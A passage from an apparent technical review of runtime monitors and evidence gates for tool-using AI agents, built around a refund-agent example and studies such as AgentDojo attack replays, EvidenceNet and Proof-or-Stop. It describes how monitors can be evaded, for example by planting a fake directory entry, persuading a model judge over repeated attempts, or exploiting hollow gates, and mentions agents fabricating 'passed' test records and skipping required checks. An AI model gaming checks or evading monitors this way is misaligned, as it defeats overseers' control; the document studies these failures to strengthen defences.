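Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, calls writing formal rules "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems, because an analysis is only as good as its rules. In one study of an air-traffic protocol, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours. A larger study took over 1,000 hours of preparation for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each. These figures overstate the preparation a monitor needs, since they include building a model of the system, which runtime verification doesn't require.

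Rozier also describes NASA requirements that mix how a system is built, how it should behave and why it satisfies regulations, sometimes in the same sentence. A refund policy written for human staff is probably not much tidier. An instruction like "Refund obvious duplicates promptly" sets a goal but leaves the reader to decide what counts as obvious and which records to check.

Engineers can test a set of rules for some flaws automatically. A satisfiability check finds rules that no run could satisfy, and the replacement test for vacuity finds parts of rules that don't affect whether the rules pass. Neither detects a missing rule. A coverage check comes closest, because it tests whether the rules together address all of a system's behaviors, but Rozier notes that researchers define coverage in several ways and that measuring completeness remains largely an open problem. A company can at least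 list its agent's write tools and confirm that each has a rule. This would reveal that a gift-card tool has no rule, but not that the refund rule lacks a condition.

### When the log has holes

Basin and colleagues call a monitor's input a trace only if its events appear in the order in which they happened, and observations otherwise. Most distributed systems supply only observations, because it is hard to reconstruct the true order of events on different machines. Suppose a refund agent looks up C2 at 10:00 and a colleague refunds it at 10:01. If the billing system's clock runs two minutes slow, the log may show the colleague's refund at 9:59, before the lookup. A rule that requires no change to C2 since the lookup would then allow a second refund.

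*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) lists other ways the record can fall short. Networks lose messages, and operators may have to remove details from a log to keep them confidential. The requirements can also change while a long-running system operates, so rules that were adequate at launch may not remain so.

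An event missing from the log can make a monitor block a legitimate action if the rule requires that event, or allow a wrongful one if the rule requires that the event did not happen. If the agent's lookup of C2 is missing, "once lookup(C2)" evaluates to false, and the monitor blocks a legitimate refund. If the colleague's refund is missing instead, "no change to C2 since the lookup" still evaluates to true, and the monitor allows a wrongful refund.

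One remedy is to let a condition be unknown as well as true or false. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) applies a related idea to privacy laws such as HIPAA, which protects health records in the United States. Its method checks as much of a policy as the log allows, keeps the remainder, and checks that again as the log grows. For C2, the remainder might be "no colleague has refunded this charge". An auditor can wait for the missing entries, but a monitor that checks a refund before it is issued has to allow it, block it or refer it to somebody.

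### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The contract covers refunds but not gift cards, so the agent issues a $49.99 gift card without a lookup | Write the rule |
| Rule too coarse | Any lookup permits the refund, so a lookup of C1 is enough | Tie the lookup to the charge |
| Wrongly typed event | The monitor labels a failed request as a successful lookup of C2 | Correct the labels |
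| Unrecorded fact | The customer's bank has already reversed C2, but no log that the monitor reads contains the reversal | Record the fact or query its source |

These need separate work. A more expressive logic helps with coarse rules, for example, but it can't supply a fact that nobody recorded.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

The replay study by Kekatos and colleagues contains all four gaps. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting or canceling something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for the first class is:

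always, for every a: destructive(a) → once approved(a)

The rules flagged the harmful step in 347 of 483 multi-step attacks from STAC (71.8%). On AgentDojo, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

A fault in the monitoring software is unlikely to have caused the errors. On STAC, MonPoly flagged the same 347 attacks as its formally verified version, an independently developed monitor and a program the team wrote.

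The false alarms arise mainly because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs records an approval, so each rule flags every action in its class. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. The share of runs flagged therefore depends heavily on how often a job involves risky actions. On banking tasks, where moving money is routine, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, compared with 16.5% and 11.1% on travel tasks.

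The mistaken match on "ack" also distorted the first results. The program treated 595 calls as approvals when they only invited people to Slack or removed them. Each one switched off the rules for the rest of its run, so inviting a colleague to Slack counted as permission for any later payment. After the team corrected this and a similar error, detection on Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

Rules of this kind also can't detect some harm. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records labeled safe or unsafe, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information, but the rules check only the type of action.

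### Tying the rule to the payee

Kekatos and colleagues also tried narrower rules that use what the traces do contain. They describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In one, the agent pays a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, the agent pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The type of action is the same in both, but this rule distinguishes them:

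always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

A payee counts as known if their account number has already appeared in a structured sender or recipient field. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared in a directory or contact field.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: approval before any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
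| Banking: transfers only to known payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: approval before sending data out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: email only to known contacts | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule lowered the detection rate by 9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 20, though the latter drop represents only five of 25 harmless banking runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and 37 from 1,376 harmless office runs. They couldn't have added any, because the general rules already flag everything the narrower ones do.

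A false-alarm rate of 24% is still too high for blocking payments. People have good reasons to pay someone for the first time, and the traces contain no approvals that would distinguish those payments from fraud. An attacker who can write into the trace can also make a new payee look like a known one.

### Why the approvals were missing

AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals because its format doesn't allow them. Every run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user can't reply to approve an action after the agent proposes it.

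STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, so approvals are possible in them. Kekatos and colleagues searched those messages for phrases that grant permission and found them in 39 of the 483 attacks. The permission came before the harmful step, where it could have affected a monitor's verdict, in only three attacks.

They then ran the same search on 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. Those runs average 7.08 user messages, and 1,039 of them (52.5%) contain permission before a write call. So ordinary customer-service traces can contain the evidence the five rules require. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

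About 89% of the τ-bench runs contain a write call, and in roughly four in ten of those the search found no permission, although the policy requires it. Either the agent acted without permission or the customer gave it in words the search missed. A monitor enforcing an approval rule would have to tell these cases apart, because it should block only the first.

### Twelve fields for a better trace

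Besides the gap in approvals, none of the three attack collections records real times, the state of the data before and after an action, or whether an action is reversible. In 1,545 AgentDojo banking runs, Kekatos and colleagues could evaluate rules about action types and payees, but no rules that depended on an approval or a time limit.

They propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. The table shows what each group could add to a refund rule.

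| Fields | What a refund rule could check |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Whether the lookup of C2 is recent enough |
| Actor, tool, action | Whether the agent or a human colleague issued an earlier refund |
| Object, recipient | Whether the lookup concerned C2 and the money goes to the right customer |
| Source, trust domain | Whether the amount came from the billing system or from a message |
| Approval ID, session ID | Whether an approval covers this refund and belongs to this conversation |
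| State before, state after | Whether C2 was already refunded |

Kekatos and colleagues say that the software running the agent has all of this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it should take little extra work. That seems right for the time and the tool, but finding the state of a record may require a separate query. They also warn that a field for approvals will stay empty if users never get a chance to approve anything.

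### Every step complies, but the whole run doesn't

If each rule covers only one step, a violation can go undetected even when the trace contains everything relevant. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the policy.

Their simplest example is a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but together they come to $270, and no check adds them up. A refund agent could likewise exceed a customer's $100 daily limit by correctly refunding three duplicate charges of $49.99. Every refund would have its own lookup, so an evidence precondition on each refund would pass.

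In another example, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, which takes the total to $285,000, but the check does not run again.

Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate single-step checks can't solve this, because no single step contains both the rule and the final total. That is true of a guard that sees one call at a time, but a monitor that reads the whole trace can handle both cases. The logic Basin and colleagues use has operators for sums and counts, so a rule can limit the total refunded to one customer in 24 hours. For the insurer, the monitor can recalculate the total just before the agent issues the quote. Someone still has to realize that the rule is needed, and the sum will be wrong if the customer has two accounts the company hasn't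 linked.

Two further examples are harder to fix. In one, an insurance application must go to a more senior reviewer if it has three or more exceptions to the guidelines. It starts with four. One component merges two versions of an address, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. Each removes one exception, so the final check finds only one left. No single removal would have avoided the review, because the count falls below three only at the second removal, whichever component makes it.

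In the last example, each component passes a summary of an application to the next. The original contains five facts that together call for further review, including a $180,000 loss "under investigation". One summary keeps the amount but drops "under investigation", and the underwriter sees only one of the five facts and approves the application. Each summary is faithful to the one before it. Kurady and colleagues cite a study in which facts that set the context fell from 25% of a source to 9% after one round of compression.

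A monitor can recount the exceptions or return to the original application only if the system kept them. If a component deletes an exception instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recover it. Deciding whether a discrepancy is material also takes judgement. If the monitor uses a language model similar to the one that made the first decision, it may get the same answer.

These four cases are illustrations, and Kurady and colleagues don't measure how often such violations occur.

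### Facts the agent never sees

In the insurance example, the original application contained the facts, but the summaries left them out. Sometimes the decisive fact never appears in the agent's context. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent lists three files with harmless names and shares them all. One, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. HR had put it in the folder temporarily, and nothing the agent could see marked it as restricted.

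A rule requiring the agent to list the files before sharing them would have allowed this, and one requiring it to read each file's access label would have blocked every request, because none of the agent's tools returns that label. The same could happen with C2 if the fraud team had frozen the customer's account but the billing record didn't show it. The lookup would be recent, successful and about the right charge, but the refund would still be wrong.

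Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones. Each of five models committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. The agents had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these numbers. Adding the company's general policies to the prompt, still without the hidden labels, reduced violations from 286 of 300 risky runs to 122. Even with the policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed violations in 25% of its risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

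They also applied two checks to the finished runs. A filter that searched visible content for signs such as salary terms and dollar amounts caught 40% of the violations. Their own system, Sentinel, caught 267 of 304 (88%) and raised five false alarms. Sentinel has access to a map of the company's people, documents and projects, including the hidden labels. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the map and tests the result against seven rules.

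Sentinel had an unusually good map, because the researchers designed it together with the test cases and included every fact the rules needed. To test a worse map, they removed entries at random. This test scored Sentinel differently, and the share of violations it blocked fell from 100% with the full map to 87% with a tenth of the entries missing and 52% with half missing. False alarms stayed at zero, so in this test the missing facts only made Sentinel allow more violations.

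The effect of missing facts depends on which are missing as well as how many. Deleting the labels that distinguish internal from external people and documents reduced the share of blocked violations to 40%, while deleting the labels for a document's permitted audience reduced it only to 90%. Wu and Gong conclude that the hard part is building and updating the map, since better rules can't make up for a fact that it lacks. They regard this as an engineering problem, because companies already hold the facts in their directories and document systems. But those systems won't hold every fact, and HR's reason for leaving the file in that folder may have existed only in somebody's memory.

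### Can a program learn the rules instead?

If people forget rules, a program might be able to work them out from documentation and past runs. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) asked language models to infer a contract for each of 100 made-up tools, listing what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The table compares the inferred contracts with the correct ones using F1, which combines the share of inferred items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. A perfect score is 1.00.

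| What the model received | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Contract exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The above and the input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| The above and recorded runs (Claude Opus 4.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The first four rows are averages over several models, so part of the improvement in the last row may come from using a strong model. But the recorded runs did include information missing from the documentation. Several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events, while the next tool needed the identifier of a specific event. In the runs, that identifier appeared after the search.

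Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to decide which tool an agent should see at each step. The contracts Claude Opus 4.8 produced from documentation showed the agent the correct next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps, and those it produced from recorded runs did so in all 283. Agents completed 98% of tasks with the best learned contracts, 99% with the correct contracts, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

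These are good results for choosing the next tool, but they don't show that a program can learn evidence preconditions. The contracts mostly describe what a tool needs to run. The models probably inferred preconditions so easily once they had the input format because it lists these needs, such as a charge number and an amount for a refund. It doesn't show that the company also wants someone to check for an earlier refund. The perfect score is also limited evidence, since the recorded runs and the test steps both came from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks.

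Rozier notes that learned specifications in general depend heavily on which runs the program observed, and that they may include irrelevant details. Suppose a special restriction affects one refund in 1,000. The chance that it never appears in 500 recorded refunds is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and a program can't learn a condition from runs in which it never mattered. If every recorded agent happened to open the customer's profile first, the program might also turn that habit into a requirement and cause false blocks.

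Successful traces can also include near misses, in which the agent skipped a required lookup but still got the right outcome. If agents skip a required lookup in 10% of successful refunds, the chance that 50 successful examples all contain it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A program that requires only the steps common to every success would almost certainly drop the lookup. It could instead require any step that appears in, say, 80% of successes, but that could still leave out required reads, since GPT 5.4 omitted at least one before nearly half its write calls in successful retail runs.

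Babu and Iyer suggest that failed runs could reveal preconditions that successful ones don't, and recommend that people review the contracts for high-risk tools. Failed runs would help when a tool rejects a call and returns an error. But a near miss is recorded as a success, so a program that learns from outcomes would treat it as evidence that the agent didn't need to check.

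## Which stronger checks close which gaps?

Most ways of passing a check emptily can be fixed, but no single fix stops them all. Ordinary code can reject evidence that concerns the wrong object, is out of date or comes from the agent itself. Deciding whether accurate evidence is strong enough takes judgement, and testing whether an agent ignores its evidence requires further runs of the agent.

### Tying evidence to the lookup that returned it

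The payee rule for banking agents allows a transfer only if the account number has already appeared in a structured sender or recipient field. To test how easily an attacker could defeat this rule, Kekatos and colleagues took runs it had flagged and, in each, added one line naming the attacker's account to the material the agent reads. When the line was formatted as a directory entry, the rule stopped flagging 94.0% of 403 banking runs, and the corresponding email rule stopped flagging 99.0% of 203 office runs. Quoting or forwarding the entry worked just as well, but a mention in ordinary prose changed no verdicts.

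One possible repair is to count only tool results and ignore messages. This fails because the attacker's text can itself look like a tool result, and the email rule already had this restriction. Kekatos and colleagues instead require the value to come from the answer to a lookup that the agent issued:

known(p) ⟺ once (lookup(t) and next result(t, p))

Here t identifies a call and "next" refers to the following event, so the payee p counts as known only if p appeared in the answer to call t. A planted line is not the answer to any call, so it cannot make a payee known. Under this rule, no planted line changed a verdict, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before.

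The two rules return the same verdicts on untampered traces, so a company that tested only on ordinary traffic could not tell the sound rule from the broken one.

Kekatos and colleagues note that the new rule would not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. The rule also treats past senders as known, so an attacker might get into the genuine records by, for instance, sending the customer a small payment. They propose further conditions, such as requiring a contact to predate the session and a new payee to be explicitly confirmed, but the recorded runs lack the fields needed to test them.

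The rule also wouldn't stop the refund agent that writes "C2: eligible, $49.99" in a case file and reads it back, because the agent did issue a lookup and the case file returned the answer. To block this, the contract has to specify which system may supply the answer.

### Naming the source and the query

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system that does this. It decides whether a group of agents has finished reconfiguring a computer network. A contract lists every observation needed and gives each one a source router, an exact query, a test of the result and a rule for how recent it must be. A trusted program has each query run and records the answer, so nothing an agent writes can create or alter a record.

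To test this, the researchers replayed three successful runs three times under each of five conditions. They compared EvidenceNet with a check that read the evidence but ignored where and when it came from.

| Evidence | Network correct? | Content-only check accepts | EvidenceNet accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Another record substituted | yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
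| Collected before a fault | no | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | no | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only check accepted all 27 cases with a wrong source, a substituted record or stale evidence, and EvidenceNet rejected all 27. EvidenceNet also uses a language model to assess the evidence, but removing that model changed none of these decisions.

The network was correct in 18 of the 27 cases. Judged by outcome alone, these are false blocks, but they resemble near misses because the evidence on hand did not establish that the network was correct. The system can collect the right evidence and try again.

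All 45 cases come from three original runs, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't give an error rate for real networks. EvidenceNet also assumes that routers report their state accurately and that the program recording the answers does so accurately. Digital signatures wouldn't remove the need to trust the routers, because a router can sign a false report.

### How fresh is fresh enough?

EvidenceNet treats all its evidence as stale after any successful configuration command. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how many legitimate actions such rules block. In one of its cases, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it. Before the promotion runs, someone else changes the snapshot's record. The promotion is no longer safe if the change records a failed validation, but it is still fine if the change only updates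 an audit field. Either change raises the record's version number from 17 to 18.

The researchers tested 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database and timed each change to land just before the write. They compared three guards.

| Guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes that caused a block | All attempts completed safely | Unlisted hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
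| The record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| A listed condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

Without a guard, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. All three guards reduced this to zero for the conditions the researchers had listed in advance.

The 80% figure depends on the benchmark's mix of changes. The version guard blocks after any change to the record itself, and 80% of the harmless changes were of that kind. In a separate test with 16 other programs writing to the database, the version guard blocked 4.8% of attempts unnecessarily when 10% of those programs' writes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. A company whose records rarely change would have far fewer actions blocked unnecessarily.

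The rule "no change to C2 since the lookup" is a version guard. If a colleague adds a note to C2's record, the agent has to repeat the lookup. A guard on conditions would test only whether C2 is still eligible, not refunded and $49.99, so the note wouldn't trigger another lookup.

A condition guard checks only the conditions that somebody has listed, so it let through all five hazards that the researchers had left off the list, including an approval that expired after the agent read it. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five because those three changed the record that the agent was about to write. No guard stopped the other two, where the decisive fact was in another table. In one, an agent deleted a file that another job had just started to use. For an irreversible action, a company might reasonably accept the version guard's extra blocks to get some protection against conditions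 it forgot to list.

The check and the write also have to happen as one step. A program that did them separately performed no better than no guard when the researchers forced a change between the two. With random timing, at most 0.2% of its attempts ended in an unsafe write. Many agent monitors have this gap between check and write, because they approve a call and then forward it. To close it for refunds, the payment system itself would have to test the conditions as it pays.

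A version guard can also fail if the agent supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small models, each including the version the model expected to find. Some of these numbers were wrong, sometimes matching the new version, and 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding program used the version it had recorded itself.

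### Evidence the agent cannot write

The direct remedy for fabricated test records, like those in Nidus, is to have another program run the tests and record the result. For this reason, Ng and colleagues count rerunning a test suite as hard evidence, along with comparing database snapshots.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to coding agents. It treats "tested" or "done" as a claim until machine-checkable evidence supports it. The evidence must be recent and belong to the current version of the source code, so an agent can't pass the tests, change the code and reuse the old result. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a similar gate for changes to a task's status. Only the gate can change the official status, so an agent can't change it by editing the status file.

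*Proof-or-Stop* compares ways of running a coding agent on 24 tasks with deliberately introduced faults. It counts how often each process amplified a fault that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A simple loop did so in 31 of 1,800 cases and the gated process in 2. A process that had a reviewer, but did not make the review a condition for going ahead, did so in 14. Enforcing the review seems to matter as well as having one. The gated process improved on the simple loop by only 1.6 percentage points, and every run used models from one family.

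The system also rejected all 18 kinds of tampering that the researchers tried on its receipts. However, Huang and colleagues use "proof" to mean evidence that the gate accepts under stated assumptions, not proof that the program is correct. If the tests are weak, a genuine record of passing them is weak evidence of correctness.

Requiring independent evidence may not stop an agent from skipping a step. After the chip-design agent skipped its required checks, Gorinevski wrote the procedure into the rules as a sequence, so the system rejects evidence for a later check until it has evidence for the earlier ones.

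### A proof with every request

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and requires the agent to justify each tool call with a mathematical proof. The parties first write a contract in a formal language. For every call, the agent must then prove that the call keeps to the contract regardless of what the tool returns or what is hidden from the agent. A program named the Airlock works out the exact statement to be proved, and a small proof checker verifies the agent's proof before the call runs.

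In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to a named consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the system records each answer. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too.

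The agent has to look up the rating before booking because it can't produce the proof without it, so nobody had to write a separate rule requiring the lookup. Similarly, a contract that said "refund only eligible charges" would force the agent to look up C2, and looking up C1 wouldn't help.

This approach can also stop an agent from taking a forbidden action under another name. A contract that limits the money leaving the company covers a balance adjustment as well as a refund, provided the adjustment tool's formal description includes the payment.

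The guarantee holds for any agent, even a malicious one, but it relies on the proof checker, the Airlock's software and accurate descriptions of the tools. Writing those descriptions and the contract takes substantial work, although companies could reuse them for common tasks such as payments. The agent also has to find the proofs, which may take much more computation than checking them.

Some clauses depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties choose an "expert" in advance, such as a specific model and prompt, whose verdict counts as true under the contract. Checking whether C2 duplicates C1 would probably need such an expert. The proof would then establish only that the expert called C2 a duplicate, so if the expert was wrong, the refund would be wrong too.

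### Can a language model judge whether the evidence is enough?

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a gate called JevAct that combines code with a model's judgement. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into code and a set of yes-or-no questions. The code handles facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation, and gives each answer a probability. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%.

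With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the researchers ran parts of the gate separately on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every write call sent back once, with no check | 50.0% |
| Model's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and model | 72.0% |

Code alone produced most of the gain. Adding the model solved about two more tasks in a single trial, which could easily be chance. Sending calls back at random helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate, so that agent may have benefited more from a second attempt than from the judge's verdict.

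The results on telecom tasks look stronger. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On these tasks the gate also checks whether the agent is giving up too early, which may account for much of the gain. The improvement did not appear when a different model played the customer.

JevAct sends a write call back at most twice, and the agent's next proposal then runs without a check, so an agent that persists can get a forbidden call through. The questions also missed 42 of the 101 incorrect write calls that the researchers examined, because the questions covered the company's policy but not what the customer had asked for.

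The EvidenceNet study tests more directly whether models notice bad evidence. Zhang and colleagues prepared 24 sets of evidence, each with one of four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 every time the researchers ran the test. A short program rejected all 24. It had the advantage of being written for exactly these kinds of defect, but they were not obscure.

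### What if the agent persuades the judge?

A model that reads the conversation may also believe what the agent or the customer writes there. The damage depends on how the company combines the judge with its coded checks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, compare a coded check with a combination in which both the code and the judge must approve. If α is the share of bad work that a check accepts and β is the share of good work that it rejects, then

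α(code and judge) ≤ α(code)
β(code and judge) ≥ β(code).

Bad work that passes both checks must have passed the code check, so adding the judge cannot let more of it through, however poor the judge is. Persuading the judge doesn't help an attacker get past the code, though a bad judge can still block legitimate work. If approval from either one were enough, the inequalities would reverse, and an attacker could get around the code by persuading the judge.

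The guarantee is least useful when coded checks can't settle the question, which is when a company most needs a judge. For example, the coded checks will pass C2 whether it is a duplicate or a second purchase. Only the judge can then prevent a wrong refund, so an agent that persuades the judge that C2 is a duplicate will get the refund paid.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a judge accepts a bad refund 5% of the time, and the agent can reword its case and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company can limit the number of attempts, as long as it refuses the call once the agent reaches the limit. JevAct instead lets the call through unchecked. The company can also show the judge only the two billing records, without the agent's arguments. A reviewer like ACCORD's, which makes its own read calls,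 would depend less on the agent's choice of evidence.

Agreement between models cannot replace a record. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) applies this rule to agents that test computer security by requiring a procedure outside the model to accept the evidence for a finding before the finding can appear in a report as fact.

### Checks that run but constrain nothing

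All of these repairs depend on the check being sound. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) proves that an agent under the system's control cannot finish with a false report of success, assuming that the check behind each report is sound. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on their own catalogue of 69 automated tasks, in which an agent does some work and a program called a gate decides whether to accept it.

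Some of the gates were hollow, meaning they ran and returned verdicts but would accept worthless work. In a task to repair a set of accounts, the gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to law reports on its own list, so it missed invented cases cited to any other report.

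These gates pass even when there is nothing to check. The fix is to check first that the work exists, for example by requiring that all the original transactions are still there.

A gate can also be hollow because the agent supplies the value that the gate tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation, and the "passed" records in Nidus fit that description. Requiring the record to exist doesn't close this gap, because the record already exists. The gate has to get the value from a source the agent doesn't control.

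To find hollow gates, the researchers took work that a gate had correctly accepted, damaged it in a known way and submitted it again. The program that did the damage had no access to the gate's code, so it could not favor faults that the gate would catch. They also had five AI agents write subtler faults after seeing only the purpose of the task. These tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and been released. In most cases, the gate accepted bad work, but a few gates rejected good work or misreported a rejection as an error in the gate itself.

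The repaired gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. Because the same tests had guided the repairs, the researchers left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 cases (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One gate accepted a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings and nothing under them. The researchers had fixed this fault in another gate but had not applied the fix to similar ones.

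A company could test its refund monitor in the same way by taking a legitimate trace, replacing the lookup of C2 with a lookup of C1, a timeout or an old result, and checking that the monitor blocks the refund each time. Dos Santos proposes inserting a plausible but fabricated receipt that matches no recorded action. The 23.3% figure is a reason to keep inventing new kinds of damage, since passing the old tests mostly shows that someone has already fixed the flaws they expose. The company should also test unaltered legitimate traces, because a monitor that blocks every refund would pass all the other tests.

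This method tests a gate by altering the work the gate examines, so it can't find faults in the software that reads the gate's verdict. Two AI agents that audited the code found three self-attested checks there. One tested an installation program against a stand-in for the real system that accepted every installation, including ones the real system would refuse.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

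None of the repairs so far tests whether an agent relies on its evidence. A company can test this by rerunning cases with altered records, as the SafeActBench experiments did. It runs the same case many times in a copy of the billing system where no real money moves, leaving the decisive record unchanged in some runs and reversing it in others. Everything else has to stay the same and be consistent with the altered record, or the agent may be reacting to the inconsistency.

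Suppose an agent issues the refund in 18 of 20 runs when C2 is eligible and in 4 of 20 when it isn't. The estimated effect of the record is

D = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

The record clearly makes a difference to this agent, although with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.48 to 0.92.

The two rates don't establish that the record made a difference to any particular refund. Even if they are exactly right, between 10% and 20% of runs would have ended in a refund whether or not the record showed the charge was eligible. The maximum is 20% because that is how often the agent refunds an ineligible charge, and the minimum is 10% because the two rates add up to 110% and so must overlap by at least that much. Since the agent refunds 90% of eligible charges, between 11% and 22% of its legitimate refunds would have gone ahead even if the record had shown the charge was ineligible,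 and nobody can tell which ones.

Before letting a refund through, a company could test the decision by rerunning the agent's last step with the record reversed. If the agent still tries to issue the refund, that is a good reason to have a person review the decision. If it refuses, that is only one more observation, because a language model may decide differently the next time.

The method is most useful for judgements that code can't check. For example, the company could alter the records so that C1 and C2 are clearly two purchases, perhaps by giving them different delivery addresses, and see how often the agent still calls C2 a duplicate.

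The wording around the evidence can matter as much as the evidence. Zheng and colleagues blocked agents whose proposed action had become unsafe and varied the message the agents received. The table shows how often the agents retried the action in 1,839 cases.

| What the agent received | Tried again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
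| "A precondition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The current record was the same in the second and third rows, but agents were about five times as likely to try again when the message mentioned only a version change. The models also differed greatly. With that message and the current record, Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 86.7% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 1.2%. These are small models, so the rates may not apply to the models companies use for refunds. But a company that changes its agent's model or the format of its records should probably repeat the test, because the earlier result may no longer hold. An agent that can tell it is being tested may also give the record more attention than it does in real use.

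### What each repair leaves open

| Repair | What can still get through |
|---|---|
| Tie evidence to the agent's own lookup | Stale or thin evidence, and notes that the agent wrote and then looked up |
| Name the source and the exact query | A false answer from the right source, and accurate evidence that is too thin |
| Block if the record has changed | Relevant changes in other records |
| Test the conditions again at the moment of writing | Any condition that nobody listed |
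| Have another program produce the evidence | Genuine results from weak tests |
| Require a proof with each call | Errors in the contract, the descriptions of the tools or the expert's verdict |
| Add a model as a judge | Thin evidence that the judge accepts, by mistake or because the agent persuaded it |
| Test the gate with damaged work | Kinds of damage that nobody tried, and faults in the software around the gate |
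| Rerun the agent with the evidence reversed | Individual decisions that ignored the evidence |
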